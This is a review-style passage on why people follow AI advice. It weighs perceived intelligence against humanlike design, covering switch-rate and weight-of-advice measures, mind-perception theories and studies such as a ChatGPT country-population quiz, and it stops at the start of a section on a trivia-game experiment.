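# Perceived intelligence and humanlike presentation as causes of reliance on AI advice

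## The question, and how reliance on advice is measured

Reliance on AI advice means following an AI system's recommendation when making a decision. Psychologists and computer scientists study it because people now ask AI systems about their health, work and relationships, and sometimes change a decision because of the answer. Researchers usually call the source of a recommendation the advisor, which may be a chatbot, a robot or another person.

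Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 adults in the United States 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. For example, a participant who picked Colombia as larger than Germany might see that ChatGPT had chosen Germany, the correct answer, and switch. This advice contradicted the participant's answer on about 39% of questions, and participants switched in 58% of those disagreements. Switching barely improved their accuracy, which rose from 62.7% to 63.1%, because the advice was right about as often as they were. The experimenters had copied the "ChatGPT" answers from people who took the quiz earlier, and about 62% of those answers were right.

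One explanation for why people switched is humanlike presentation. Many AI systems have a name, a voice or a face, call themselves "I" and chat in a friendly way, and users may respond to them as they would to a person. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) take roughly this view of chatbots in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, where they treat humanlike language as the most fundamental of the language model features that lead people to rely on them too much. Another explanation is perceived intelligence. People may follow the AI because they believe it knows things and can reason, in which case they would also follow a system with the same reputation but no humanlike features. The country quiz may support this explanation, since the advisor had no face or voice and offered no small talk, only a famous name and an answer. The two explanations could both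 be true. A pleasant voice might make an advisor seem more competent, and people might then follow its advice because it seems competent.

Designers and legislators who want users to stop following bad advice need to know which explanation is right. If presentation drives reliance, removing the face and the first name should reduce it, and a rule against humanlike design would protect people. If belief in the system's ability drives reliance, people would still follow bad advice from a plainer machine, and it would be better to show them how often the machine is wrong. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* raises the legal concern that users who wrongly see a mind in a chatbot may also wrongly trust it.

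### The judge-advisor experiment

Nearly all the evidence comes from one kind of experiment, the judge-advisor system, which *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* credits to the psychologists Sniezek and Buckley. The participant, or "judge", answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer, which may repeat the first one. Judges often earn a small bonus for being right. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* lists typical questions, such as what year the Suez Canal opened or how much a stranger in a photograph weighs. Researchers first used the method with human advisors and later with algorithms and AI systems.

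Researchers need the first answer to tell a person who followed the advice from a person who already agreed with it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) criticizes studies that look only at final decisions for this reason. In the country quiz, participants and "ChatGPT" agreed from the start on about 61% of questions. Including the disagreements in which participants switched, final answers matched ChatGPT's about 84% of the time (assuming that nobody abandoned an answer ChatGPT shared). A researcher who saw only the 84% might conclude that people follow nearly all of the advice, when most of those matches came from questions on which they already agreed with ChatGPT.

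The judge-advisor experiment cannot score people who ask the AI before they have any answer of their own, as many do in ordinary life, often because they know nothing about the subject. Committing to an answer first may also make participants more stubborn or more thoughtful than they would be at home. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) collected a first answer before showing the advice.

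### Switch rate and weight of advice

For questions with a fixed set of answers, the standard measure is the switch rate. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes it out, under the name "switch fraction", as

switch rate = (times the user switched to the advisor's answer) / (times the user's first answer differed from the advisor's)

In the country quiz this was 58%. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance in the same way, as the probability that the final decision is the AI's recommendation, given that the person's own recommendation was different. They argue that the level of reliance has no meaning when the two recommendations agree.

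A switch rate needs a baseline, because an unsure person might change an answer for no particular reason. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, calculate one from participants' reported confidence in their first answer. If confidence is c, on a scale from 0 to 1, they estimate the probability of switching by chance as (1 − c)/2, which ranges from zero for someone who is certain to one half for someone with no idea. On the most important questions in their first experiment, which they chose because participants felt least sure of them, the baseline averaged 40%. A switch rate of 58% on those questions would be 18 percentage points above chance.

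Numerical estimates allow a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 40 coins, an advisor says 60, and the person then changes the guess to 55. The guess rose by 15, and the advice was 20 above the first guess, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who fully adopts it scores 1.

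The formula can give scores below 0 or above 1. Someone who moves away from the advice, from 40 to 35, scores −0.25, which researchers usually record as 0, as if the person had ignored the advice. When the advice is very close to the first guess, small changes can produce very large scores. For example, a first guess of 40, advice of 41 and a final guess of 45 give a score of 5. Most researchers therefore cap the score at 1.

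Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, which is low. If two people make independent guesses of about equal quality, their average is usually more accurate than either guess, so a sensible weight would be around 0.5. People tend to favour their own estimate, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. The true figure may be even lower than 0.39, because recording negative scores as 0 raises the average and Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights are missing from the literature.

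Experimenters' descriptions of the advisor affected how far participants moved towards the advice. They moved 32% of the way when the description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice. Direct experience can matter more. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reports an older general-knowledge experiment in which participants were given no description of the advisor and learned from feedback on their answers. The average weight was 0.26 for a poor advisor and 0.52 for a good one. The advisors were mostly human or anonymous, so these figures are best used as a rough guide to the scale, where 0.25 is a cautious user and 0.5 a fairly receptive one.

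The same average weight can also result from different behavior. A mean of 0.4 might come from everyone moving 40% of the way toward the advice, or from 40% of people adopting it completely while the rest ignore it. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, found something closer to the second pattern. Depending on the task, participants changed their answer noticeably in only 34% to 54.5% of cases. They seemed to decide first whether to use the advice, and then how far to move.

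### Reliance, trust, persuasion and overreliance

Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the advisor will help when the outcome is uncertain. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank's advisor but decides that the advice is still the best option available. A person can also trust an advisor in general but think its advice is wrong today. Reliance also depends on users' confidence in their own answers. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that people ignored advice when they were sure of their first answer and had little trust in the advice. Some papers blur the distinction between trust and reliance by calling the weight of advice a "behavioural measure of trust", so a headline about trust in AI may refer to what people did or only to what they said in a survey.

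Persuasion is a change of mind brought about by argument. In a typical persuasion study, people rate their agreement with a statement, talk to a language model instructed to change their view, and then rate it again. They may never have to make a decision. In the country quiz, participants relied on advice that came with no argument, so those who switched had only the source to go on. The experiments by Jones and colleagues combine persuasion and reliance, because participants discussed science and logic puzzles with a language model for up to five minutes before giving a final answer. The conversations influenced people substantially more than simply stating the answer did. Using conversations makes it harder to tell what users believe about the *advisor*, because the reasons given may be what convinced them.

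Overreliance is reliance that the advisor's accuracy does not justify. (Ibrahim and colleagues keep it apart from long-term dependence, in which people hand over so much of their thinking that they lose the skill or the wish to do it themselves.) The simplest way to define it is to look at single decisions in which the user and the advisor disagree and one of them is right:

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
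|---|---|---|
| **User follows it** | Appropriate reliance: a wrong answer becomes right | Overreliance: a right answer becomes wrong |
| **User ignores it** | Underreliance: a wrong answer stays wrong | Appropriate self-reliance: a right answer stays right |

Whether a high switch rate is bad depends on how often the advice is right. If the advice is right in 80 of 100 disagreements on two-option questions, a user who always follows it ends with 80 right answers and 20 cases of overreliance. A user who follows it half the time, at random, averages 10 cases of overreliance but only 50 right answers. If the advice were right in only 20 of the 100 cases, always following it would produce 20 right answers and 80 cases of overreliance.

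Guo and colleagues think this makes the case-by-case definition misleading. They point to experiments in which people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. The overall result suggests too little reliance, but when researchers sort the errors case by case, most are wrong recommendations that people accepted, which the table classes as too much reliance. Guo and colleagues propose comparing a person's switch rate with that of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. They call a higher rate overreliance and a lower rate underreliance. They measure separately the losses from failing to tell good advice from bad, which can be large even when the person's switch rate matches the ideal.

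The objection seems correct, at least where users cannot spot the bad advice. Both definitions remain in use, however, as do others. Some researchers also count cases in which the user had already made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because the AI changed nothing. Because definitions differ, rates of overreliance from different papers are often not comparable.

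An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows why the table needs both columns. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple AI model. The researchers picked the reviews so that the advice was right exactly half the time. Among participants who saw the advice without any explanation, those who started with a wrong answer switched to correct advice only 30% of the time, which the researchers call severe underreliance. Those who started with a right answer switched to wrong advice 28% of the time. Because these rates are so similar, people were probably just reluctant to switch, though the researchers took the 72% who resisted wrong advice as a sign that people could recognise it. Participants' accuracy fell slightly, from 55.5% to 53.9%.

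### Human against machine

Researchers first compared advice from people with advice from machines, and got conflicting results. MIT's *How we really judge AI* recounts that an influential 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion" found that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a human's, while a 2019 paper on "algorithm appreciation" found that people preferred a machine's advice. A later meta-analysis of 163 studies tried to reconcile these findings. It found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise tend to prefer humans.

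These studies are not tests of humanlike presentation, even though a human advisor is as humanlike as an advisor can be, because labelling advice as human or AI may also change how competent people think the advisor is. In a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, participants identified art periods, cities, sarcastic comments and people's income levels. Half saw advice from "a human" and half from "an AI". The advice was identical and the stated accuracy was 80% in both groups; only the label and a small icon of a person or a computer differed. On art, cities and income, most participants thought that AI would do better than the average person, and they changed their answers more often when the advice was labelled as AI. On sarcasm, 80% thought that people would do better, and the human label had more effect. This pattern is consistent with the label working by changing beliefs about competence,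 though there were only four tasks, and participants mostly expected people to do better on just one of them.

The label changes what people think the advisor is and what they think it can do, but leaves its manner and appearance almost unchanged. Users generally know that an AI with a face and a warm voice is still an AI. To test presentation, an experimenter has to use an AI advisor in every condition, keep its advice the same, and add or remove the face or the voice.

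### Why questionnaires are not enough

Asking people how much they rely on an AI, and why, is much cheaper than measuring their behaviour, but their answers predict that behaviour only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated with how often they followed the AI's recommendation at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Colombatto and colleagues found a stronger correlation between advice-taking and trust in ChatGPT on the quiz (r = 0.58), but people who thought ChatGPT was conscious reported more trust in it without following its advice more. A face or a friendly voice could likewise raise trust ratings without changing decisions, and researchers who used only a questionnaire would report this as a success or a danger of humanlike design.

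Raees and Papangelis add that high trust ratings do not show whether people followed the right advice, since users can report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them. Ratings also cannot establish whether people relied on an AI because they thought it was intelligent. Someone who has just taken an AI's advice 20 times has a reason to call it intelligent, if only to make sense of having listened to it.

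## Humanlike design, perceived human-likeness and perceived intelligence told apart

Research on reliance needs to distinguish four things. Humanlike presentation, such as a face or a first name, is a property of the product. The other three are the user's perceptions of the system. Perceived human-likeness is the impression that the system resembles a person. Perceived intelligence is the belief that it can reason, know and plan, and perceived competence is the narrower belief that it is good at the task it advises on. Attributed experience is the belief that it can feel or is conscious.

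Experimenters can add or remove a humanlike feature such as a voice, but they can only measure users' beliefs about the system, almost always by questionnaire. Much of the confusion in this field comes from questionnaires that measure two of these beliefs under one name.

### Cases in which they come apart

A chess engine beats every human player, and its interface is usually just a board, a list of moves and a number showing who is ahead. Players take its suggestions very seriously, but few would say that it resembles a person, and fewer still that it has feelings about losing. The engine is also a reason to separate competence from intelligence, since a player may trust it completely about chess moves and think that it knows nothing about anything else.

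A talking doll has a humanlike design, with a face, a name and a recorded voice that declares its affection. A child may also perceive it as humanlike and believe that it gets sad when left alone. But people don't consider it intelligent enough to advise them on decisions such as choosing a mortgage.

Some older experiments support the idea that people judge ability by performance. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which a poker-playing program's perceived intelligence depended more on how well it played than on its face. In another, people rated reliable in-car assistants as more intelligent than unreliable ones.

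People can still badly misjudge a system's competence, as when a fluent chatbot gives false answers. Mao and colleagues showed 306 people short English passages next to what looked like the result of translating them into Chinese and back. The supposed translator, "TransLingo", was a plain-text tool with no avatar, voice or persona. Some participants saw versions that ChatGPT had written to be easy to read, and others saw versions that a researcher had corrected to keep more of the original. For passages from Marcus Aurelius, the easy version kept far less of the original wording (an overlap of 0.14, against 0.45 for the corrected one, on a scale from 0 to 1). Participants rated the two almost identically, at 5.21 and 5.23 out of 7, although they could see the original. For simple stories, they rated the corrected version higher. Participants may have judged by ease of reading when the original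 was hard to follow, though Mao and colleagues did not test this directly.

The last case is a plain text box that is always right. A new user has little reason to trust it, but someone who has checked its answers for a month has strong reason to, even though the interface is the same. If the experienced user relies on it heavily, humanlike presentation cannot explain that reliance.

How humanlike a system seems to users can also differ from how humanlike its design is. Ischen (2022) concluded in a dissertation on chatbots that users might find interactive websites just as humanlike as chatbots. Experimenters who give an advisor a first name therefore have to check whether participants found it more humanlike.

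### Thinking and feeling

A well-known theory behind the distinction between ability and feeling comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The study collected 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity or personal judgment. For example, a respondent might compare pairs of characters and say which was more able to feel pain. Factor analysis, a statistical method, then grouped the capacities on which the characters ranked similarly.

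The mental capacities fell into two groups. The larger, called experience, contained hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The other, called agency, contained self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience, so people can evidently credit a being with much thought but little feeling.

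An advisor mostly needs agency, which includes memory, planning and thought, and has no obvious need for experiences such as hunger. Consciousness counts as experience, so a user who thinks ChatGPT is conscious does not necessarily think it is better informed. This fits Colombatto and colleagues' finding that such users reported more trust in ChatGPT but did not follow its advice more. Attributing experience to a being seems to matter more for how people treat it. In the surveys by Gray and colleagues, reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with its experience score and only 0.26 with its agency score.

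Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that these surveys show how people sort beings, which may differ from how they think mental capacities fit together. They instead had each participant rate a single being, at first either a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. In this and three further studies, the capacities fell into three groups: the body (hunger, pain, tiredness), the heart (pride, guilt, embarrassment) and the mind (remembering, seeing, making choices). Self-restraint and telling right from wrong, which Gray and colleagues had placed under agency, were grouped with the heart.

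The objection is a good one, but it matters little to the study of advice. Both schemes separate memory and communication from pain and hunger, so under either a user can credit a chatbot with much of what a good advisor needs without believing that it suffers.

*AI models as consciousness attributors* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes a survey in which 123 South Korean adults rated how conscious 99 passages of chatbot output seemed. The chatbot's reflections on its own thinking and expressions of emotion did more to make a passage seem conscious than its apparent knowledge did. But the same feature raised some respondents' ratings and lowered others'.

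### Warmth, competence and two kinds of trust

Social psychologists use a different pair of dimensions for judgments about other people. In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick say that anyone who meets a stranger has to judge first whether the stranger means well or ill (warmth), and then whether the stranger is able to act on that intention (competence). A good human advisor needs both the warmth that a clever salesman on commission lacks and the competence that a kind friend who knows no medicine lacks.

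These dimensions are similar to experience and agency but distinct from them. Someone can find a chatbot friendly while being sure that it feels nothing. Agency concerns whether a being can plan at all, while competence concerns how well it plans.

The model also complicates measuring trust. *Stereotype Content*, a later review by Fiske, places trustworthiness under warmth, next to friendliness. A participant who calls an AI "trustworthy" may therefore mean that it seems well-intentioned, and may have no view on whether it is usually right. To address this, many researchers distinguish cognitive trust, which rests on evidence that the advisor is able and reliable, from affective trust, which rests on feeling close to the advisor or cared for. The two overlap in practice, though one would expect a good track record to build cognitive trust and a friendly manner to build affective trust. Mao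 and colleagues cite research in which perceived intelligence was associated with both.

Humanlike design may mainly affect how warm a machine seems. In four experiments on consumer robots, Kim, Schmitt and Thalmann (2019), in *Eliza in the uncanny valley*, found that people thought more humanlike robots were warmer but liked them less because the robots seemed uncanny. Judgments of competence changed much less. If the same is true of AI advisors, giving one a face would mostly affect its perceived warmth, which is the part of trust least related to whether its advice is correct.

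### Questionnaires that mix ability with humanness

Robot researchers often measure these impressions with the Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues (2009) assembled from earlier scales and named for its purpose of helping robot makers on their way. It covers anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. Participants place the robot on a five-point scale between two opposite words. The pairs for two of the scales are:

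| Anthropomorphism | Perceived intelligence |
|---|---|
| Fake / natural | Incompetent / competent |
| Machinelike / humanlike | Ignorant / knowledgeable |
| Unconscious / conscious | Irresponsible / responsible |
| Artificial / lifelike | Unintelligent / intelligent |
| Moving rigidly / moving elegantly | Foolish / sensible |

This keeps ability out of the humanness score, as a test of the two explanations requires. It keeps feeling out less well, since "conscious" counts towards anthropomorphism. The item on elegant movement means little for a chatbot. Bartneck and colleagues point out that "artificial / lifelike" also appears in the animacy scale, and recommend checking how closely the two scales correlate whenever a study uses both. They advise using the scores only to compare designs, because nobody knows how anthropomorphic a robot objectively is.

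Other scales measure "anthropomorphism" mainly by ability. Mao and colleagues adapted theirs from a study of a self-driving car. The first item on their scale is "How smart does this MT system (TransLingo) seem?" (MT stands for machine translation). The remaining items cover how well the system understands context, anticipates text and plans its choices. Mao and colleagues call the measure "agency-oriented" and note that it leaves out appearance, personality and emotion.

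The label "anthropomorphism" can, however, mislead someone who reads only the headline result. On the simple stories, participants who saw the more faithful translations gave TransLingo 6.82 out of 10 for anthropomorphism, while those who saw the less faithful ones gave it 5.77, although the interface was equally plain for both groups. The translations differed in quality, but the researchers also recruited the groups at different times, which may account for part of the gap. The anthropomorphism scores were also very hard to distinguish from the trust scores. On an index where values near 1 mean that two scales measure practically the same thing, the pair scored 0.87, compared with 0.71 for perceived intelligence and trust. People may have expected TransLingo to translate well because they thought it was smart. That interpretation is at least as reasonable as the conclusion that they trusted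 it because it seemed human.

Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026), in *The right kind of human-like*, offer the clearest map of the problem. They collected responses from 373 people and divided the perceived human-likeness of text chatbots into three parts:

- **Appearance**, which they measured both as a general impression and through specific humanlike features.
- **Capacity**, which covers the capacity to feel and desire, to communicate, to choose and to think.
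- **Personality**, which covers competence, warmth and morality.

Finding a chatbot humanlike includes believing that it can think and that it is competent. This is a fair description of how people talk about humanness, but it causes trouble in a study of reliance. Suppose one chatbot scores 6 out of 7 for thinking and competence and 2 for appearance and warmth, while another scores the reverse. Both have an average human-likeness of 4. If people follow the first chatbot's advice and ignore the second's, the average cannot explain why. And if a study finds that "human-likeness" predicts reliance, the competence items may account for the whole result.

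The remedy is to report the parts separately. Ischen and colleagues also recommend asking people directly how humanlike the chatbot seemed, in addition to using the indirect scales, because the two kinds of question measure different things.

### Social actors or objective machines

Suppose an experimenter gives an AI advisor a human voice but leaves its advice unchanged. Two well-known theories lead to opposite predictions about whether people will follow the advice more.

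The first theory is "computers are social actors" (CASA). In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass argued that people respond to computers, television and other media as they do to real people. In their studies, people were polite to computers and treated machines with female voices differently from those with male voices. Reeves and Nass argued that the brain evolved to react automatically to any social signal, because for nearly all of human history only living creatures behaved socially. On this view, giving a computer a voice should make people defer to it more, much as they might hesitate to contradict a person.

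The theory does not require anyone to believe that the computer is a person. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) explains that the theory's founders distinguished these automatic reactions from anthropomorphism, which they considered a conscious belief. A voice could therefore increase reliance even in users who are sure their computer isn't human, and a questionnaire on perceived human-likeness might miss the whole effect.

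*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports the early experiment closest to advice-taking. In it, 56 students ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a bottle of salt tablets, by their usefulness for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged comments with a computer, whose ranking the researchers had set to differ from the student's by a fixed pattern, and ranked the items again. Students who expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer moved closer to its ranking than students who expected to be evaluated separately. Telling students that they and the computer were both on the "blue team" made no difference.

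This is evidence that a social relationship can change reliance, because the computer's comments were the same for everyone. It is weaker evidence about humanlike design, because the experiment varied what students thought was at stake, and a shared evaluation is a practical reason to cooperate with anybody. The students who shared an evaluation also rated the computer's information as better, so they may have followed its advice because they thought it was better.

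Evidence for the theory has also been hard to replicate. In a 1994 experiment on politeness, participants rated a computer tutor at 5.6 out of 10 when they answered on the same computer and 4.5 when they answered on an identical one next door, as if they were being polite to the tutor. Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people and found a rating of 5.7 in both cases. Heyselaar attributes the change to social reactions fading once a technology is no longer new. But the original groups had only ten people each, so the effect may never have been as large as it looked. Today's participants may also have assumed that the two computers shared their data and been polite to both.

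Being polite to a desktop computer is different from relying on a chatbot, and not everyone thinks that the result applies to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* defends the theory for chatbots because they are still an emerging technology and give richer social signals than a desktop computer could. The first reason gets weaker every year. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised version of the theory, in which people gradually learn separate habits for dealing with machines and stop applying the ones they use with other people. If so, humanlike cues might have less effect on experienced users.

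The rival theory is the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar has studied it with colleagues. In the experiment reported in *Machine Heuristic* (2019), 160 people made airline reservations with either a machine or human agent, and they were more willing to give their credit card details to the machine. According to Penn State, where Sundar works, the type of agent made no difference to people who did not hold this belief. Sundar suggested that people think machines do not gossip or have designs on their private information.

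If users also think that machines are accurate and impartial, a human face or a chatty manner might make an AI advisor *less* persuasive by reminding them of people, who make mistakes and have motives. This is an inference, because the airline experiment compared a machine with a human and did not test humanlike presentation. The experiment was also about disclosing a card number, which is different from taking advice.

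The prediction should also depend on the task. *Machine heuristic* (2024) lists "expert", "efficient" and "fair" among the traits people associate with machines, but also "rigid" and "superfluous". *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) distinguishes a positive heuristic, that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative one, that they cannot make nuanced, subjective judgments. A machinelike advisor would have an advantage in working out loan interest and a disadvantage in judging whether a remark was sarcastic. Vodrahalli and colleagues found roughly this pattern with their human and AI labels.

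The link between labels and the heuristic may be weakening, though. In *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026), people noticed whether a source was human or AI, but this did not systematically change their evaluations. Evaluations differed only among people who believed strongly in the machine heuristic.

### Two routes from a voice to a decision

A pleasant voice could increase reliance directly, if users find it awkward to reject the advice and follow it without thinking any better of it. It could also increase reliance indirectly, by making the advisor seem more competent. Both effects would raise the switch rate, but they call for different remedies. Showing users the advisor's error rate should weaken the effect of perceived competence but may do little about awkwardness.

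Researchers try to separate the routes with mediation analysis. They estimate two effects and multiply them:

indirect effect = (effect of the cue on the belief) × (effect of the belief on reliance, with the cue held constant)

In an invented example, participants switch to the advisor's answer in 40% of disagreements when the advisor has no voice and in 45% when it has one, so the total effect of the voice is 5 percentage points. The voice raises perceived competence by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. Among participants who had the same version of the advisor, each extra point of perceived competence goes with 8 more percentage points of switching. The indirect effect through perceived competence is therefore 0.5 × 8 = 4 percentage points. The remaining 1 percentage point is the direct effect, which includes every route the researcher did not measure.

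The two effects can also cancel out. If the voice added 4 points to the switch rate by making the advisor seem capable and took away 4 by making it seem less objective, the rate would not change. A voice that has no overall effect on reliance in an experiment may still have had two opposite effects, which is one reason to measure beliefs even when behaviour stays the same.

In *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, Huo, Li and Lin (2026) showed 536 people in China one of two videos about sleep, both labelled as AI-generated. Half saw a stylised avatar that stood mostly still, and the rest saw a more realistic presenter that gestured, greeted them and addressed them directly. In their statistical model, the realistic presenter increased social presence (the feeling that someone is there), which was associated with higher credibility, which in turn was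 associated with more trust in the information. The indirect effect on trust through this chain was 0.203, while the direct effect was −0.041, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Huo and colleagues assigned the videos at random, then measured presence, credibility and trust on the same questionnaire a moment later. They warn that only the first link, from the video to viewers' perceptions, is experimental. Any of the three measures might have influenced the others, so we can't conclude that the presenter won trust because it seemed present and credible.

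In another invented example, half of the participants are AI enthusiasts, who rate the advisor's competence at 6 and switch in 60% of disagreements. The other half are sceptics, who rate it at 4 and switch in 40%. Both groups switch out of habit, and their ratings do not influence their decisions. Giving the advisor a voice raises everyone's rating by half a point but changes nobody's decisions. Across participants, each point of perceived competence still goes with 10 percentage points of switching, so the estimated indirect effect is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points, offset by a direct effect of −5. Publishing only the indirect effect would wrongly suggest that the voice increases switching by raising perceived competence.

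The error comes from comparing enthusiasts with sceptics, so adding participants would not reduce it. Questionnaires that mix ability with humanness add to the error, because two scales with similar questions will correlate even if neither belief affects the other.

A better test would change the belief without using the voice. The experimenter could show a random half of the participants a record in which the advisor was right 90% of the time, and show the others a record of 60%. Half of each group would hear a voice and half would read text. If the better record raises the switch rate, that is much stronger evidence that perceived competence matters. If the voice also raises it, and by as much among people who saw the better record as among those who saw the worse one, the voice probably works through something other than perceived competence.

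## Do users who think an AI intelligent follow it more?

Colombatto and colleagues designed the country quiz to test whether people's beliefs about ChatGPT's mind are associated with following its advice. The 410 participants answered the 40 questions and rated ChatGPT's capabilities. Those who thought it more intelligent switched to its answers more often. Among participants who thought it equally intelligent, those who credited it with more feeling switched less often.

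Participants gave ratings from 1 to 100. They first judged whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences, and then how capable it is of 20 mental states. Ten were related to intelligence, such as knowing, reasoning, memory and planning, and ten to experience, such as fear, guilt, happiness and resentment. About half gave their ratings before the quiz and the rest afterwards. All had read a short introduction describing ChatGPT as a chatbot that had attracted attention for its detailed and articulate answers.

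ChatGPT's average rating was 59 for intelligence and only 12 for experience, so most people gave it roughly the profile that God had in the surveys by Gray and colleagues. About 43% chose the lowest possible score for consciousness.

### Consciousness and stated trust

In the quiz, users who rated the chatbot as more conscious tended to switch slightly less (r = −0.10). People who worry about humanlike AI often assume that such users will follow it more.

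Colombatto and colleagues tested this with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The data were about 50 times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one, which is strong evidence against a positive link. Whether the true correlation is zero or slightly negative remained unclear, even though the researchers had extended recruitment from 200 people to 500 in the hope of settling it. (They excluded 90 of the 500, mostly for failing to remember what ChatGPT had just answered.)

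Stated trust showed the opposite pattern. People who thought ChatGPT more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general (r = 0.25). The correlation fell to 0.11, with inconclusive Bayesian evidence, when the question was about its advice on the country quiz, which was closer to the decisions people were actually making. General trust did correlate with switching (r = 0.41), but it evidently also reflected something unrelated to whether people took ChatGPT's advice on the quiz.

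Consciousness ratings may have predicted so little partly because the word "consciousness" covers both thinking and feeling. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious tended to rate it higher on experience and, less strongly, on intelligence. If higher intelligence ratings go with more switching and higher experience ratings with less, the two associations could roughly cancel out.

### How large the two links are

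To separate them, Colombatto and colleagues predicted each person's switch rate from both ratings at once. Leaving out the constant, and with the switch rate in per cent, their model is:

switch rate = 0.31 × intelligence − 1.04 × experience + 0.01 × (intelligence × experience)

At first sight, experience seems to matter three times as much as intelligence. That would be a misreading, because the last term makes the slope for each rating depend on the other. The −1.04 applies only to someone who rated ChatGPT's intelligence at zero, which the scale did not even allow. For everyone else the slope for experience is −1.04 + 0.01 × intelligence, which gives:

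| Rated intelligence | Difference in switch rate for 10 more points of experience |
|---|---|
| 0 | −10.4 percentage points |
| 30 | −7.4 |
| 59 (the average) | −4.5 |
| 90 | −1.4 |

The slope for intelligence changes in the same way. At the average experience rating of 12, it is 0.31 + 0.12 = 0.43, so an intelligence rating 10 points higher goes with about 4 percentage points more switching. For a typical participant, the two links are therefore about equal in size and opposite in direction.

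These figures are rough because the published 0.01 is rounded from a value between 0.005 and 0.015. That range would put the average person's slope for experience anywhere between −0.74 and −0.15. The interaction was also not statistically significant in this model, so the pattern down the table may be partly noise.

A second, exploratory model predicted each decision instead of each person's overall rate. It gave slopes of 0.44 for intelligence and −0.45 for experience, again about equal in size. These slopes are in different units from the figures above, so the close match between them is a coincidence. The margins of error were much narrower in this model, but they may be too small, because a dozen or so decisions by one person are not independent evidence about how beliefs relate to behaviour.

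Colombatto and colleagues call the link with intelligence strong and the link with experience weakly negative, but the two differ little in size. The evidence for the link with intelligence is firmer, because the confidence interval for experience in the main model ran from −2.04 to −0.04, almost reaching zero.

People who think ChatGPT knows and remembers things would understandably take its word on a factual question, but the negative link with experience is more surprising. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts, though the quiz did not test this explanation. The average experience rating was 12 out of 100, so the slope must also depend heavily on the minority who gave high ratings, and they may be unusual in other ways. For example, frequent users of companion apps such as Replika thought ChatGPT more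 conscious and also switched less.

### Perceived intelligence and real accuracy

People's ratings of ChatGPT's intelligence had almost nothing to do with how accurate its advice was, so any tendency to follow it more when it seemed intelligent is hard to explain as a sensible response to good advice. Each participant saw the answers of one of ten earlier quiz-takers, whose accuracy varied. Participants who happened to get more accurate advice did not rate ChatGPT as more intelligent (r = 0.05). The correlation was about the same (0.06) among those who gave their ratings after the quiz, when they had seen all 40 answers. People with better advice did not switch more, either.

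Participants had little chance to learn how accurate ChatGPT was, though. They got feedback only on whether they remembered its last answer, and nobody told them which country had more people. Someone unsure about Colombia and Germany therefore couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's answer was right. The switch rate stayed high, at 57% in the first half and 60% in the second.

So these people already had an opinion of ChatGPT and didn't change it. This did little harm because the advice was about as accurate as their own answers, but the same faith in a worse advisor would have lowered their scores. We also can't count on confident users to check the advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who reported relying more on the AI made less use of the underlying evidence when deciding (r = −0.29).

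### Greetings before a hidden answer

An earlier experiment, *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), linked reliance to perceived competence using a very different task. Fifty people played a geography trivia game with two AI agents. For each question, players saw only the opening words of the agent's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", and never the answer. They could rely on the agent, winning points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, which scored zero. The points did not affect their pay.

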